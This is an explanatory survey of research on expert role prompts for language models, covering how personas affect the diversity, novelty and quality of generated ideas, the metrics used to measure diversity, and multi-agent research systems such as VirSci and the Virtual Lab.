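# Expert role prompts for cross-disciplinary ideas from language models

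## What expert role prompts are and how idea diversity is measured

A role prompt tells a language model to answer as a certain kind of person. An expert role is one defined by a profession or academic field, such as "biologist" or "mechanical engineer". People who want ideas from a model often give it the same problem several times under different expert roles, hoping to get ideas that a single request without a role would have missed.

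Feng, Hélie and Panchal (2025), in *Enhancing design concept diversity*, gave language models seven design problems, one of which was "an innovative product to froth milk". They asked for some number of designs for that product in the plain request, and for five designs "using the knowledge base of a" mechanical engineer in the role version. Four otherwise identical requests named a chemical engineer, computer scientist, biologist or psychologist instead. Under the computer scientist role, GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, proposed frothers with features such as voice control and augmented reality.

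Other researchers word the role differently. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, put "You are a" plus the role into the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, opened with "You are acting as this persona" and then asked for ideas from that persona's perspective. They drew some of the personas at random from a large set of everyday people, such as a college student who enjoys Zumba. A model may not treat "using the knowledge base of a biologist", which specifies a body of knowledge, the same way as "you are a biologist", which specifies an identity. Asking a model to predict what a biologist would say is a third kind of request. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026)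 keeps such forecasts in a separate condition from first-person answers, and only prompts for first-person answers count as role prompts here.

Measuring the effect of a role requires a baseline in which the same model does the same task without a role. This baseline isn't enough, because models also react to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore had GPT-4 write 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" and used them as control roles. The differences among the paraphrases show how much change to expect from rewording alone, and an expert role has to produce a larger change than that.

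### What a role does to a text predictor

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything before it, and draws one. The probability of a whole answer y to problem x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. When the prompt also includes a role r, the model draws from p(y|x,r) instead. The role stays in the context for the entire answer, so it can change the probabilities at every step.

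One way to picture the plain case is as a weighted mixture. Imagine that many voices could answer the problem, each with its own habits. Then

p(y|x) = Σᵥ p(v|x) · p(y|x,v)

where p(v|x) is the weight of voice v for this problem. A role prompt moves weight toward some voices and away from others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a biologist's voice holds 2% of the weight on the frother problem. One time in ten it proposes a frother that copies the way certain frogs whip up foam nests, and no other voice ever does. The plain prompt will then produce the frog frother about once in 500 answers. A role that moves all the weight to the biologist will produce it once in ten. The idea was available all along, and the role made it fifty times as common.

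This is a picture, not a known internal mechanism. The equation is ordinary probability theory and holds for any model if one chooses suitable voices, so it isn't evidence that a model contains separate experts. It also doesn't show whether the "biologist" voice consists of a biologist's knowledge, a biologist's writing style, or a caricature based on what other people write about biologists.

Still, Deng and colleagues argue that training blends the writing of millions of people into one aggregate distribution, and that a persona works as a "sampling cue" that sends the model to a remote part of it. They infer this from how training works and from the ideas that come out; they did not look for voices inside a model. In their survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) similarly view prompts as mostly redistributing what a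 model generates within the knowledge it already has.

### Arranging several roles

Feng and colleagues define three ways to use more than one role. In parallel prompting, each role gets its own prompt in a separate session, without the other roles' output. In collective prompting, a single prompt names all the roles, and in the frother case it asks for designs from the "combined knowledge base" of the five professions. In sequential prompting, the first role produces a set of designs, and each later role receives the previous set with an instruction to "integrate or complete" the designs from the perspective of its own field. In one such sequence, the biologist revised the computer scientist's "AI-Assisted Frother" into a "Bio-Inspired Frother".

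Several copies of a model can also hold a dialogue, in which each receives a role, reads the others' messages, and criticises or debates them. Shahhosseini and colleagues expect such systems to cross disciplinary boundaries more readily than a single prompt does, though they describe their ranking of methods as conceptual.

These arrangements differ in more than their roles. Within one session, early ideas stay in the context and make later ones more similar to them. Psychologists call this fixation in people, and Deng and colleagues use the term for models too. Five parallel sessions of five ideas therefore have an advantage over one session of 25, even if the roles have no effect. A fair baseline for parallel prompting would be five fresh sessions without roles.

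### Why people expect mixed fields to help

The hope for expert role prompts comes partly from design research, which has found that teams from several disciplines tend to produce more varied and more creative solutions. Feng and colleagues start from that finding. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) supports variety with an argument about search. It compares brainstorming for a new product with prospecting for gold in rugged terrain, where only the richest mine counts. Digging around a mediocre find will miss a better one two valleys away, so it helps to start in places far apart.

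People naturally start from different regions of knowledge, which Deng and colleagues call knowledge partitioning. In their example, a birdwatcher who has to invent a fitness product might propose a hiking app that follows migration routes, while a software engineer who prefers to sit might turn a workout plan into a game. Separate sessions with one model all start from the same distribution. This weakens the analogy between expert roles and a human team, because a human biologist has knowledge that the engineer lacks, whereas five expert roles share one model.

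Ideas from separate sessions converge. Deng and colleagues ran 99 GPT-4o sessions without roles, asked each for ten fitness products, and sorted the ideas into 810 possible combinations of traits. The model's 990 ideas covered 89 combinations, while the same number of ideas from 99 people covered 208. When they repeated the test in August 2026 with a newer OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-sol, its ideas covered only 68, so the newer model did not reduce the convergence.

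Switching models does not fully solve it either. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages. In 12 of the 13 languages, two models answering the same prompt agreed more than two people did.

It is harder to say how strong the convergence is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a finding by Jiang and colleagues that models' metaphors for time fall into just two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, while many other images, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, appeared much less often. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the study had no usable human answers to compare with the models' answers. The two comparisons that do include people both find models less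 varied. I trust the direction of that difference more than any one figure for its size, because the figure depends heavily on the measure.

### Measuring how much ideas differ

Idea diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Most studies measure it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar numbers. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In examples from Meincke and colleagues, a self-heating mug and a study lamp score 0.36, and two pocket kits for mending clothes score 0.82.

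The simplest score for a set is the average similarity over all pairs, or the average distance, which is 1 minus that. For N ideas with embeddings z of length 1, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives the distance as

D = 2/(N(N−1)) · Σ (1 − zᵢ·zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

Two sets of ideas can have the same average pairwise similarity even when one consists mostly of duplicates. Suppose a set of ten contains five copies each of two ideas that have similarity 0 to each other. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are identical and 25 have nothing in common, so the average similarity is 0.44. Ten separate ideas with a similarity of 0.44 between every pair have the same average. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) also reports the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour, which would be 0 for the copies and 0.56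 for the separate ideas.

Another approach measures the share of ideas that are not duplicates. Meincke and colleagues treat two ideas as the same if their similarity is at least 0.8, a cut-off they chose by testing. They also use the rate of repeats to estimate how many unique ideas a prompt could ever yield, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking some and seeing how many they catch again.

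The share of unique ideas falls as the pool grows, because each new idea has more earlier ideas it might match. Deng and colleagues used a version of this measure with the same 0.8 cut-off and found 86.4% unique concepts in pools of 100 GPT-4o ideas, but 47.8% in the full pool of 990. The cut-off also does not carry over from one embedding model to another. With the embedding model Schaeffer and colleagues used, pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8. Different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, can therefore be counted as duplicates.

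Feng and colleagues use a determinant score, which they take from earlier design research:

Div(S) = det(L)^(1/n)

Here L is an n × n table of the similarities between items, with 1s on the diagonal. Its determinant grows with the space that the n arrows span. For two ideas with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², and the score is its square root. A similarity of 0.92 gives √(1 − 0.8464), or about 0.39, and a similarity of 0.50 gives √0.75, or about 0.87. This score is the area of the parallelogram that has the two arrows as sides, which flattens as the similarity rises.

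The determinant detects the copies that the average missed. The set with five copies each of two ideas scores 0, and the set of ten separate ideas scores about 0.69. But the determinant is too sensitive to duplicates, because a single exact copy reduces the score to 0 however varied the rest of the set is. The score also depends on what goes into the table. Feng and colleagues had the model condense each design into a few professional terms and scored the terms. Their prompts ask for a profession's concepts, so the score could rise because the terms became more varied, even if the frother designs stayed much the same.

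Deng and colleagues count categories instead of using embeddings in their main analysis. A language model labels each fitness idea by its health goal (9 options), the psychological need it serves (9) and its product form (10). That makes 28 categories and 9 × 9 × 10 = 810 combinations. For example, a coaching subscription for endurance and a smart device for building strength could both appeal to the wish to make progress. Together they would cover five categories and two combinations, and they would differ on two of the three dimensions.

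Such counts are easy to interpret, but someone has to write a new list of categories for each problem, and two quite different gadgets can share a combination. The labels also vary with the model that assigns them. GPT-4o and Google's gemini-2.5-flash agreed on 76.9% of labels, and the same human ideas covered 208 combinations when one model labelled them and 224 when the other did. Like the share of unique ideas, these counts can be compared only between pools of equal size.

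No single measure captures everything people mean by diversity. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, split it into variety (how many categories a set contains), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). They built datasets that differed in one of these respects at a time and tested whether 21 embedding-based measures ranked them correctly. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. The log-determinant, which is related to the score above, ranked simulated data perfectly by disparity (a rank correlation of 1.00), but the correlation was only 0.24 for sentences from Wikipedia. Their datasets held 10,000 items each, far more than the 25 or 1,000 ideas in a typical brainstorming study, so their ranking of the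 measures may not hold for such studies, although the warning against relying on one number probably does.

### When wording passes for meaning

Embeddings reflect phrasing as well as content. Deng and colleagues give two human ideas that both amount to eating more fruit and vegetables every day but have a similarity of only 0.37. Two different products proposed by a language model, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app.

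The choice of embedding model can decide the result. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. With an embedding built for meaning, the average distances are almost equal, at 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With one built for style, they are 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. A better general-purpose embedding does not always help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tests several on solutions to mathematics problems and finds that, beyond coarse surface differences, cosine distance does not reliably detect differences in approach.

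In comparisons between people and models, sensitivity to wording tends to make models look less diverse, since they phrase different ideas in the same way. For expert roles, the error may well run in the opposite direction. A role changes vocabulary almost by design, so a measure that is sensitive to wording will count the same frother as two ideas when it is described once in a biologist's words and once in a mechanical engineer's.

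Different measures of diversity can give very different results for the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues told models "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés" and asked for metaphors again. A score for how many dimensions the embeddings occupy rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The labelling was also imperfect, because far more of the answers to the reworded prompts could not be classified. Among the answers that could be classified, the most common idea became less common, so the gain was not only in wording.

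Embeddings are still useful, but the order of conditions is more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them. Deng and colleagues checked their category counts against two embedding measures, and plain prompting was the least diverse condition on all three. The size of the gap between people and GPT-4o varied more. Relative to the scatter in the data, it was about 2.4 to 3.3 times as large on one embedding measure as on the category counts, and slightly smaller on the other embedding measure than on the counts.

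### Diversity, novelty, quality and accuracy

Diversity is a property of a set of ideas rather than of a single idea. Novelty is how far an idea departs from what already exists, and quality is whether it is feasible, useful and worth building. Shahhosseini and colleagues, following the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, treat novelty and value as separate requirements for creativity, and an idea can easily meet one without the other. A whisk, a steam wand and a jar with a tight lid make a diverse set of milk frothers, but none of them is new. Twenty-five variations on the frog frother would be new but nearly all alike. A frother that plays soothing music to the milk might be novel, but it would be low in quality because it would not froth the milk.

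Careful studies measure diversity, quality and novelty separately. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* computes diversity from the embeddings of 45,000 research ideas, rates quality on 4,500 of them, and uses a literature search to check the novelty of 900. The samples get smaller because judging ideas takes more effort than computing embeddings, which also helps explain why so much of the evidence on role prompts concerns diversity. The gold-prospecting argument depends on quality as well, since spreading out the digging doesn't help if the new sites have no gold.

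Accuracy applies to answers that can be right or wrong, such as the temperature at which milk proteins lose their shape. Researchers usually test it with questions that have an answer key, but an open request for frother designs has no key. A role could therefore improve a brainstorm while leaving the model's accuracy unchanged or even lowering it.

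## The case that expert roles draw out knowledge from other fields

A language model's training text covers far more fields than any one person could study. The optimistic view of expert roles is that much of this knowledge goes unused when someone just asks for, for example, a better milk frother, and that naming a profession is enough to bring it into the answer.

Suppose the role is "food chemist". Text by and about food chemists covers the proteins that hold milk foam together, so the model becomes more likely to start from that concept. It may also borrow a method from the field, such as timing how long the foam lasts at several temperatures, or object that a device tuned for cow's milk could fail with oat milk, which contains different proteins. Probably the best argument for expert roles is that two words can point the model to knowledge the user could not have listed. A mechanical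 engineer who has never thought about milk proteins could not have asked about them, but could still enter "food chemist" as the role.

Prompting guides give advice based on this argument. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) recommends combining several experts in one answer, such as a clinician, a medical researcher and a public health expert for a medical question. According to the guide, this makes answers more accurate, deeper and less biased.

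An expert role draws out knowledge from another field only if the model has that knowledge, leaves it out of a plain answer, and includes it because of the role. The last condition is hard to establish because a role prompt often comes with a longer answer, extra rounds of revision, a literature search or advice from a human researcher, and any of these could improve the result without a role.

### The 2023 results that made expert roles popular

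Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, assigned roles in two steps. They first wrote a message that set up the role, such as an excellent maths teacher with the user as a student, and collected several replies in which the model accepted it. They then put that message and the reply that best fitted the role before every test question, so that the model answered as if the conversation were already under way.

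With gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, an OpenAI model from June 2023, this procedure beat the plain question on 10 of 12 reasoning benchmarks and roughly matched it on the other two. Accuracy on AQuA, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. The largest gain, from 23.8% to 84.2%, was on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words.

Last Letter requires no expertise, though. For the names "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", the plain prompt produced "saznln". In the role of a teacher, the model went through the names one at a time and arrived at "sann". For a task about coin flips, the role was a coin that always knows which side is up. This role raised accuracy from 55.2% to 89.4%, but the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised it to 98.8%. Across the 12 benchmarks, accuracy was higher with the role than with that instruction on 9. Kong and colleagues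 conclude that a role works as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning, which is different from supplying a field's knowledge.

Their comparison of roles suggests the same conclusion. It gives the percentage of correct answers on AQuA and SVAMP, two sets of mathematics problems.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 53.5 | 75.3 |
| Maths teacher | 63.8 | 83.8 |
| Mathematician | 60.2 | 82.3 |
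| Police officer | 59.8 | 82.3 |
| Farmer | 59.8 | 82.2 |
| Doctor | 56.3 | 74.4 |
| Writer | 55.5 | 82.0 |
| Careless student | 51.6 | 68.7 |
| Beginner at maths | 45.3 | 72.9 |

The farmer role produced about 60% of the teacher role's gain on AQuA and about 80% on SVAMP, and scored within half a point of the mathematician role on both. So most of the improvement did not depend on mathematical expertise. Some of it may have, since the teacher role scored highest on both sets, and the careless student and beginner roles scored lower than no role. The model does adapt to the kind of person in the prompt. But wording mattered at least as much as the choice between teacher and farmer, since a bare one-sentence version of the teacher role reached only 57.1% on AQuA.

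In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write its own expert roles. They gave it three example requests, each paired with a description of a suitable expert, and had it write a similar description for a new request. GPT-3.5 then answered the request with that description in its prompt. GPT-4 compared answers to 500 requests and judged the expert version better in 48.5% of cases and the plain version better in 23%.

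One of their examples suggests how an expert role could work without drawing out hidden expertise. For the request "Describe the structure of an atom", the model wrote a long paragraph about a physicist who understands subatomic particles, electron shells, and the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. The expert answer then explained which forces hold an atom together. The plain answer left this out, but the description of the physicist had already named those forces. In effect, the model wrote itself an outline, and one that didn't mention a physicist might have worked as well.

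The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, so a judge that favours long answers would have preferred them anyway. Adding a fixed line instructing the model to imagine being an expert in the relevant field did not change the length. Xu and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and later tests that did were less favourable. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) reports an average gain of 1%, too small to distinguish from chance.

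In *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) had one model play every member of a panel, a method they call Solo Performance Prompting. The prompt contains a general instruction and two worked examples. The model first lists the participants the task needs, including a leader named "AI Assistant". It then writes a remark from each participant, drafts a solution as the leader, writes the others' criticism, and revises the draft until they all approve. All of this happens in one session, so the method is a form of collective prompting with a dialogue added.

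One of their tasks tests this view almost directly. The model has to write a coherent story that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions on unrelated subjects, and a program counts the correct answers in the text. In one example, a question was about the last song on the singer Jay Chou's second album. GPT-4 added a "Jay Chou Fan" to the panel and, in that role, named the right song before starting the story, while the plain prompt produced factual errors.

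The panel raised GPT-4's score from 74.6% to 79.9% with five questions and from 77.0% to 84.7% with ten. The method also raised its scores on a word-guessing game (75.4% to 79.0%) and on logic puzzles (57.7% to 68.3%). It did not help GPT-3.5 or Llama2-13b-chat. The Llama model often stopped after listing the participants.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the trivia result. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 criticise and revise its own draft without personas. This needed about three times as many calls to the model and scored 76.9% with ten questions, no better than the plain prompt. Specific personas also beat a version with only the assistant and a generic "Expert", but that version sometimes ended before the model gave a final answer, which lowers the score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Detailed profiles did not improve on short names such as "Film Expert", so the long descriptions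 in ExpertPrompting may be unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues also found that all the prompting methods scored about the same when the story had to include only one answer, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that personas draw out knowledge. If "Jay Chou Fan" gave access to facts that GPT-4 could not otherwise reach, the benefit should have appeared with a single question too. A more likely explanation is that the panel makes the model write down each answer before it has to fit ten of them into a plot. The study lacks a comparison that would test this, using a prompt with no personas and an instruction to answer all the questions before writing the story. Wang and colleagues leave open how much a persona improves knowledge of a particular field.

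*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety, and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a later method that keeps the experts separate. The model invents several experts, answers the request as each one, merges the answers, and picks the best of the merged and individual versions. Making several attempts and choosing among them could help even if every attempt came from a plain prompt with no expert role.

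### Systems built for research across fields

Expert roles are attractive for work on open problems that cross fields, which is very different from answering trivia or doing arithmetic. For *PersonaFlow*, Liu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) first interviewed ten researchers. All ten described trouble with the methods and jargon of other fields, and some said they struggled to find the right expert or explain what they needed to one.

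PersonaFlow simulates those experts. The user enters a rough research question, and GPT-4o proposes three experts, whose profiles the user can edit. After the user chooses one, the system turns the question into search queries and collects papers from Semantic Scholar, a database of research literature. GPT-4o then uses those papers to criticise the question from the expert's point of view, and the system suggests revised questions. The user can repeat the cycle with the same expert or with others.

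In the main study, 21 researchers from eight institutions each completed one round with a single expert, filled in a survey, and then continued with several experts. Their average rating of how helpful the criticism was rose from 3.78 to 4.56 out of 5. Participants who used more experts also tended to rate the revised research questions as more creative (correlation of 0.37). One participant said the experts had added behavioural psychology to the final questions.

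All of these outcomes are users' perceptions. Liu and colleagues did not systematically check the accuracy of the simulated experts or the quality of the papers those experts recommended. The study also does not isolate the effect of using several roles, because every participant used them in the second round and built on the results of the first. In that round, participants had more practice, a better question, and more papers and criticism to choose from. Quantity may have mattered, since participants who created more items of any kind on their screens, according to the system's logs, rated the criticism as more helpful.

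The study had no baseline tool either. Liu and colleagues say they left one out because sessions already ran to more than an hour and a half and the researchers they interviewed had found ordinary chatbots too generic. A useful baseline would have kept the literature search and removed the experts. For example, one participant found nothing interesting in the first batch of papers, noticed that none mentioned AI, rewrote the research question to include it, and got better suggestions. The tool helped there by exposing a vague question, and a search engine without the experts might have done the same.

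Thirteen of the 21 participants also edited expert profiles to match their own backgrounds, which undermines the purpose of consulting another field. Participants often wanted experts with authority, too. One turned a persona into a Stanford computer science professor, expecting pickier reading recommendations. After several rounds, the research questions became narrow and sometimes repetitive.

*Many Heads Are Better Than One* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes VirSci, a system in which agents, or copies of a language model with separate instructions, discuss research ideas without a human. Each agent receives the profile of a real scientist, with research interests, citation counts and past collaborators but no name. A randomly chosen leader invites colleagues, and the team chooses a topic. The agents then take turns proposing and refining ideas while the system retrieves related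 papers. They rate their confidence in each idea, vote on the novelty of the top three, and write up the winner as an abstract.

With GPT-4o, human raters gave VirSci's abstracts an average novelty score of 5.24. The single-agent system AI Scientist scored 4.94, and HypoGen, which also uses several agents, scored 4.78. HypoGen's lower score suggests that using several agents is not enough by itself to make abstracts more novel. The researchers adjusted the settings to make the three systems more comparable, but the systems still follow different procedures from start to finish, so the comparison doesn't show that the roles caused VirSci's lead.

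An experiment in VirSci tests the effect of expertise more directly. The researchers fixed the team at four or eight agents and varied the share of members with distinct research topics. The novelty score was highest when about 50% or 75% of the members had distinct topics, and lower when fewer members or all of them did. This is some of the better evidence that the content of the roles matters, because the number of agents and the procedure stayed the same.

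Their novelty score is

ON = (HD × CI) / CD

where HD is the distance between the abstract's embedding and those of the five most similar older papers, CD is the same distance for newer papers, and CI is the average citation count of those five newer papers. An abstract therefore scores well if it is unlike past work and close to recent work that other scientists cite a lot. On 200 abstracts the score had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of novelty, which is decent but leaves plenty of room for the two to disagree. A more varied team may also choose different topics and so retrieve different papers, in which case part of the effect would belong to the literature search.

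Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*, applied the approach in a physical laboratory. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that can bind to a virus. The team wanted ones that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes COVID-19, a problem that draws on both biology and computer science. They start by observing that many scientists cannot easily consult experts from several fields.

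In the Virtual Lab, a principal investigator agent leads agents in other roles, such as immunologist, machine learning specialist and scientific critic. According to the preprint *The Virtual Lab*, all the agents discuss the agenda in team meetings, single agents carry out specific tasks in individual meetings, and a human researcher gives high-level feedback. Together they worked out a procedure that started from four known nanobodies. It used the protein language model ESM to evaluate mutations, AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how the proteins fit together, and the modelling software Rosetta to refine the results.

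The procedure produced 92 designs, which the researchers made and tested. Two showed particular promise against recent variants, according to CZ Biohub, the research institute where the tests took place. A scholarly commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, identifies them as a mutant of the nanobody Nb21 that gained binding to the variants JN.1 and KP.3, and a mutant of Ty1 that gained binding to JN.1.

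Whether a protein binds is far more concrete evidence than a survey rating or a novelty score, because it doesn't depend on how expert the designer sounds. The result shows that agents with different scientific roles can do useful work across fields, but not that they needed the roles. Specialised software evaluated the mutations, and much of the biological knowledge was in that software and in the four starting nanobodies. The agents mainly contributed the plan that connected these tools, which is real interdisciplinary work.

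The effect of human guidance is also hard to separate from the effect of the roles. CZ Biohub reports that the human researchers wrote only about 1% of the words in the conversations, but word counts are a poor measure of guidance. Choosing a good problem takes very few words, and Stanford University (2025) describes a human doing this before the lead agent took over. To isolate the effect of the roles, researchers would have to give the same model the same tools, meetings and human advice, remove the professions, and test that team's nanobodies too. The critic would be especially interesting to study separately, because CZ Biohub calls that agent essential and looking for errors isn't specific to any field.

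### Reasoning models that already argue with themselves

In 2023, models reasoned in steps on some tasks but needed a prompt to do so on others. Developers have since trained models to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) examined this reasoning in two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other areas. They found that the reasoning often reads like a conversation among several people, although nobody had assigned any roles.

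They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to label the reasoning, and compared each model with a related one that lacked the reasoning training. For reasoning of similar length, DeepSeek-R1's was 21 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a shift of perspective, and QwQ-32B's was 38 points more likely. Gemini also divided each text into voices and described each one's personality and expertise. It found five voices in the reasoning about a chemistry problem, including a sceptical verifier and one that recalled similar reactions. It found seven when DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence in a more creative style, including one that objected whenever a new version added something that wasn't in the original.

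The expertise of these voices varied more in the reasoning models than in the comparison models, according to an embedding measure. The reliability of this result depends on the judge, Gemini, which could count a mere "wait" as a new speaker. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. It estimated the number of speakers well (a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true number), but was less accurate about how much their expertise varied (0.55), which is the estimate relevant to expert roles.

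In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they also found an internal feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and amplified it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. It also led the model's reasoning to activate a wider range of features related to particular fields, such as programming and finance.

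That pattern fits the idea that varied expertise helps, but number puzzles require little knowledge of finance. The same intervention also made the model check its work and backtrack more often, which is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. Separate training experiments support the broader importance of conversation. When Kim and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and proper formatting, the models' reasoning began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective, though neither was rewarded.

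These findings support one premise of the case for expert roles, that a single model can produce several useful points of view. They also weaken the reason to assign those points of view in the prompt, at least on problems with checkable answers. In 2023, a teacher role got GPT-3.5 to work through the Last Letter task step by step, but a current reasoning model works that way without being told to. Kim and colleagues did not compare assigned roles with the points of view that arise unprompted, so their work doesn't establish that roles are redundant.

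Expert roles may still help with open problems. Several of the voices in the examples perform functions, such as checking and proposing alternatives, rather than representing professions. A reasoning model could recheck its frother design a dozen times without bringing up milk proteins, and the words "food chemist" would still point it there. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), a follow-up to the same research, adds that today's reasoning models are also limited to a single conversation, which it compares to the transcript of a town hall meeting. A single conversation is open to fixation, which separate sessions reduce with or without expert roles.

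## The case that a role only changes where the search for ideas begins

Asking a model to act as a food chemist might make its ideas for milk frothers more varied even if the role adds nothing that a food chemist knows. Given a plain request, the model keeps returning to the same few popular ideas, and almost any role could move it away from them. On this view, a role changes where the model looks for ideas but adds no skill. A paleontologist could be as useful as a food chemist, as long as the other sessions don't also start from paleontology.

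Deng and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument. They write that a sampling cue is "not a transfer of human cognitive ability", so for them the name "Elon Musk" is useful if it leads to ideas that other sessions miss, whether or not Musk is actually creative. Unlike the optimistic view, their account predicts that roles with no connection to a problem can produce more varied ideas than the names of people famous for solving it.

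### Early tests with famous names

Earlier work had recommended famous innovators as roles for the model. In January 2024, Meincke and colleagues published a comparison of 35 prompts, most of which they tested on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompts asked for new products that would cost less than $50 and appeal to American college students. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas drawn from all the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times.

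For most prompts, the researchers ran ten sessions of 100 ideas each and calculated the average cosine similarity among the ideas in each session. Lower numbers mean more varied ideas. The human figure comes from sets of 100 ideas by different students.

| Prompt or group | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.243 |
| Chain-of-thought revision | 0.255 |
| "Extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
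| Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| Offer of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| No role | 0.377 |
| "The most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| "Entrepreneur" | 0.406 |

Giving the model the role of Steve Jobs lowered the similarity between its ideas by 0.009. That is barely more than offering it a tip did, and slightly less than the roughly 0.01 that Meincke and colleagues give as the threshold for statistical significance. With the role of the most boring person alive, its ideas were almost as varied as with no role. Calling the model an entrepreneur made its ideas more alike, but adding "extremely creative" made them less alike, so the adjective seems to have mattered more than the profession.

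These results are weak evidence against roles in general, because each session used a single role for all 100 ideas. If a role only moves a session to another region of ideas, there is no reason to expect 100 ideas from the Steve Jobs prompt to be more spread out than 100 from the default prompt. The combined ideas should be more varied when different sessions get different roles. Meincke and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared the first 50 ideas from several prompts and found little overlap. They recommended generating smaller pools with different prompts and combining them.

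Some of the large gain from chain-of-thought revision may come from a change of model. The procedure did not fit into the older GPT-4's context, so that row of the table comes from a newer version. But in longer sessions comparing the revision prompt with the plain prompt, both on the newer version, revision still gave more varied ideas until about the 750th idea, where its advantage disappeared.

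### How a role can help without adding ability

A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose every idea for a milk frother belongs to one of five families: whisks, steam, shaking, ultrasound and pressurised gas. Without a role, the model proposes a whisk with probability 0.80 and each of the other four with probability 0.05. A family with probability p appears at least once in n independent answers with probability

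1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In ten plain answers, a whisk is almost certain to appear, and each of the other four families has a 40% chance. The expected number of families is therefore about 1 + 4 × 0.40 = 2.6.

Now suppose five roles give two answers each. Each role favours a different family with probability 0.80 and gives each of the other four a probability of 0.05. Steam will be missing only if both answers from the role that favours it are about something else (0.2² = 0.04) and so are all eight answers from the other roles (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The chance of both is less than 3%. The same holds for every family, so the ten answers cover about 4.9 of the five families on average.

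The roles made the search more efficient but did not make the model any better at designing frothers. It could already produce all five families, and about 66 plain answers would cover as many of them as the ten answers with roles.

The roles also had to differ from one another. If three of the five roles favour whisks and the other two favour steam, ten answers cover about 3.2 families. If all five favour steam, the number falls to 2.6, the same as with the plain prompt, even though steam was rare under that prompt. Five steam engineers would have this problem however skilled they were.

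The example leaves out which family makes the best foam. It also assumes that different roles steer the model towards different families, which only an experiment can establish.

### Testing personas against people

In the first of two studies, Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 GPT-4o sessions without roles. They recruited 121 people online and excluded anyone who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, where they could have consulted a chatbot. The people and the model gave their ideas one at a time, and the model had its earlier ideas from the session in its context.

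The study also included two conditions with roles, again with 99 sessions each. In one, the role in each session was a different fitness entrepreneur, such as Chip Wilson, who founded the yoga clothing company Lululemon. In the other, it was a different ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who once campaigned for library funding, or a father who appreciates the discipline of ballet.

GPT-4o covered 164 trait combinations with the entrepreneur personas, up from 89. It covered 208 with the ordinary personas, the same number as people did. So roles that mostly had nothing to do with fitness produced more varied fitness products than roles based on people who had built the industry.

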